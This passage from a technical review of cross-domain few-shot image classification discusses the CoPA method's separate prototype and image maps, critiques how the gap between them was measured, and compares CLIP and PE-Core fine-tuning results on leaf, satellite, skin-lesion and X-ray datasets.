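For the five other datasets, Li and colleagues trained the adapters at ten times the learning rate they used for the eight training datasets. This makes the method harder to use than it looks, because a user would have to decide beforehand whether a task is unfamiliar enough to need the higher rate.

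### Separate maps for prototypes and images

The linear map in these experiments transforms images and prototypes in the same way. *Mind the Gap Between Prototypes and Images in Cross-domain Finetuning* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two need different transformations, because a prototype contains what the images of a class have in common, whereas an image also contains incidental details.

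Tian and colleagues measured the gap between prototypes and image embeddings on support sets from the encoder's eight training datasets. They scaled every embedding and prototype to length one, averaged each group, and took the distance between the two averages. Averaged over 600 tasks per dataset, this distance ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 with the frozen encoder and from 0.06 to 0.17 after they trained a shared linear map. In two-dimensional plots, prototypes and images occupied separate regions. When they moved the two groups slightly further apart by hand, the validation loss fell.

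Their method, CoPA, borrows its training loss from CLIP but uses prototypes in place of captions:

1. Compute the support embeddings and class means once with the frozen encoder.
2. Apply one linear map to the images and a second one to the prototypes.
3. Pair every support image with a copy of its class's prototype. The loss falls when the members of a pair become more similar to each other than to the members of other pairs.
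4. Train both maps for 50 steps, then assign each query to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity.

CoPA widened the gap to between 0.42 and 0.60. With an encoder trained on eight datasets, average accuracy on the five other datasets was 70.9% with CoPA, compared with 69.4% with a shared map. With an ImageNet encoder, CoPA raised accuracy on twelve other datasets from 66.6% to 68.7%. Adding CoPA to the adapters raised the five-dataset average from 77.3% to 78.7%. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on traffic signs but fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10.

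The gains are real but modest, and the explanation for them is doubtful. Much of the gap could come from how Tian and colleagues measured it. If all classes have the same number of images, the average of the unscaled class means equals the average of the unscaled images, so there is no gap. Scaling to length one creates the gap. For example, two vectors of length one that are 60 degrees apart have a mean of length 0.87, and stretching this mean to length one moves it away from both.

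One can estimate the size of this effect on ImageNet, where images had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to their own class's prototype and 0.69 to other classes' prototypes. The images of a class therefore average to a point about 0.79 of the way from the origin to its prototype, and the prototypes average to a vector of length about √(0.69/0.79) = 0.93. Scaling alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.21 × 0.93 = 0.20, compared with a measured 0.19. The estimate is only approximate, since for Omniglot it gives 0.17 and the measured gap was 0.11. Still, it shows that prototypes and images can lie in different regions without containing different kinds of information.

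Tests of CoPA's components also cast doubt on whether sharing a map is the main problem. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the five other datasets.

| Maps | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One shared map | Prototype loss | 69.4 |
| One shared map | CLIP-style loss | 69.7 |
| Two maps | Prototype loss | 68.6 |
| Two maps | CLIP-style loss (CoPA) | 70.9 |

With the ordinary prototype loss, separate maps lowered accuracy, and Tian and colleagues found that the maps overfitted the support set. The same two maps scored only 59.2% when trained with the prototype loss and CoPA's other settings, so the training settings strongly affect accuracy. The number of weights does not explain CoPA's advantage, because a shared two-layer network with as many weights scored 66.3%.

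Tian and colleagues offer a second explanation, which fits these results better. Support images resemble their own prototypes too closely because the prototypes are computed from them, and widening the gap between the two counteracts the resulting overfitting. In 1-shot tasks, where each prototype is computed from a single image, CoPA gained only 0.2 points over a shared map on the five datasets.

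### Results with image–text encoders

The highest recent accuracies on leaves, satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays come from image–text encoders such as CLIP. To classify an image, these models usually compare its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", one per class. The phrase replaces the prototype and adds information that five images cannot supply. These results therefore reflect the progress of current methods on the four datasets, not the accuracy of class means.

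The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent. Most of the figures come from a March 2026 comparison of several methods by Zhang, Zou and colleagues. The third row comes from *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, published in May. PE-Core is a newer image–text encoder. CoOp trains only the text side, by adjusting the vectors that represent the words of the phrase. LoRA trains small additions to the encoder's weight matrices, much like the adapters above.

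| Encoder and method | Image encoder | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC2018 | ChestX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CoOp | Frozen | 93.31 | 85.88 | 45.78 | 23.35 | 62.08 |
| CLIP, LoRA | Fine-tuned | 95.88 | 93.31 | 52.22 | 24.61 | 66.50 |
| CLIP, *Attention Sink* method | Fine-tuned | 97.42 | 93.49 | 56.73 | 26.12 | 68.44 |
| PE-Core, LoRA | Fine-tuned | 97.25 | 94.07 | 58.81 | 24.44 | 68.64 |
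| PE-Core, LoRA with Zhang, Zou and colleagues' method | Fine-tuned | 98.13 | 94.83 | 61.41 | 26.77 | 70.29 |

The best average accuracy is almost ten points above the 60.6% that a fine-tuned ResNet-10 reached in 2020. Accuracy rose by 16 points on satellite images, 13 on lesions and nine on leaves. It rose by less than one point on X-rays, where even the best method is still only about seven points above guessing.

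Adapting the image encoder still improves accuracy at this scale. With the same CLIP encoder, LoRA scored 7.4 points higher than CoOp on satellite images and 6.4 points higher on lesions. Even with one example per class, LoRA averaged 56.07% and CoOp averaged 51.77%. Adapters trained with the prototype loss had gained very little in 1-shot tasks. LoRA probably gained more than those adapters because the class names give each support image a target other than itself.

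Fine-tuning an encoder to match images with class names can conflict with fine-tuning it for prototypes. Zhang, Zou and colleagues gave PE-Core extra training to separate classes visually, and its accuracy at matching images with class names fell from 59.4% to 49.4% on lesions and from 94.0% to 89.0% on satellite images. In these experiments, classification by image features alone became more accurate, so the same training might help a prototype classifier.

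Their own method does the opposite for the first 150 of 250 training epochs. One loss term compares the support images with randomly chosen support images instead of the correct class vectors, which disrupts the separation by appearance. Another term gradually makes the similarities between images match those between their class names. Together the two terms raised PE-Core's average from 68.64% to 70.29%.

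Overlap with the pretraining data is harder to judge for CLIP than for ImageNet encoders. CLIP learned from about 400 million image–caption pairs collected from the web, which also contains leaf photographs, satellite pictures and medical images. Its training data may therefore include images like those in the test sets, or even some of the same ones. Zhang, Zou and colleagues describe the setting as "source-free" because the program adapts without access to source data, but one cannot say how new the target domain is without knowing what the source data contained. Comparing frozen with fine-tuned CLIP is safer than comparing CLIP with a ResNet-10, since both versions of CLIP share the same pretraining.

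There is less evidence on these tasks for large encoders trained without text or labels, such as the DINO family. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that its training method improved average 5-shot accuracy on the four target datasets with every encoder tested. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to DINOv3's frozen features on medical images. On pathology slides, DINOv3 did much worse than encoders trained specifically for pathology, and its larger versions were not consistently better than its smaller ones. These were not few-shot tasks, so a shortage of labelled examples is unlikely to explain the gap.
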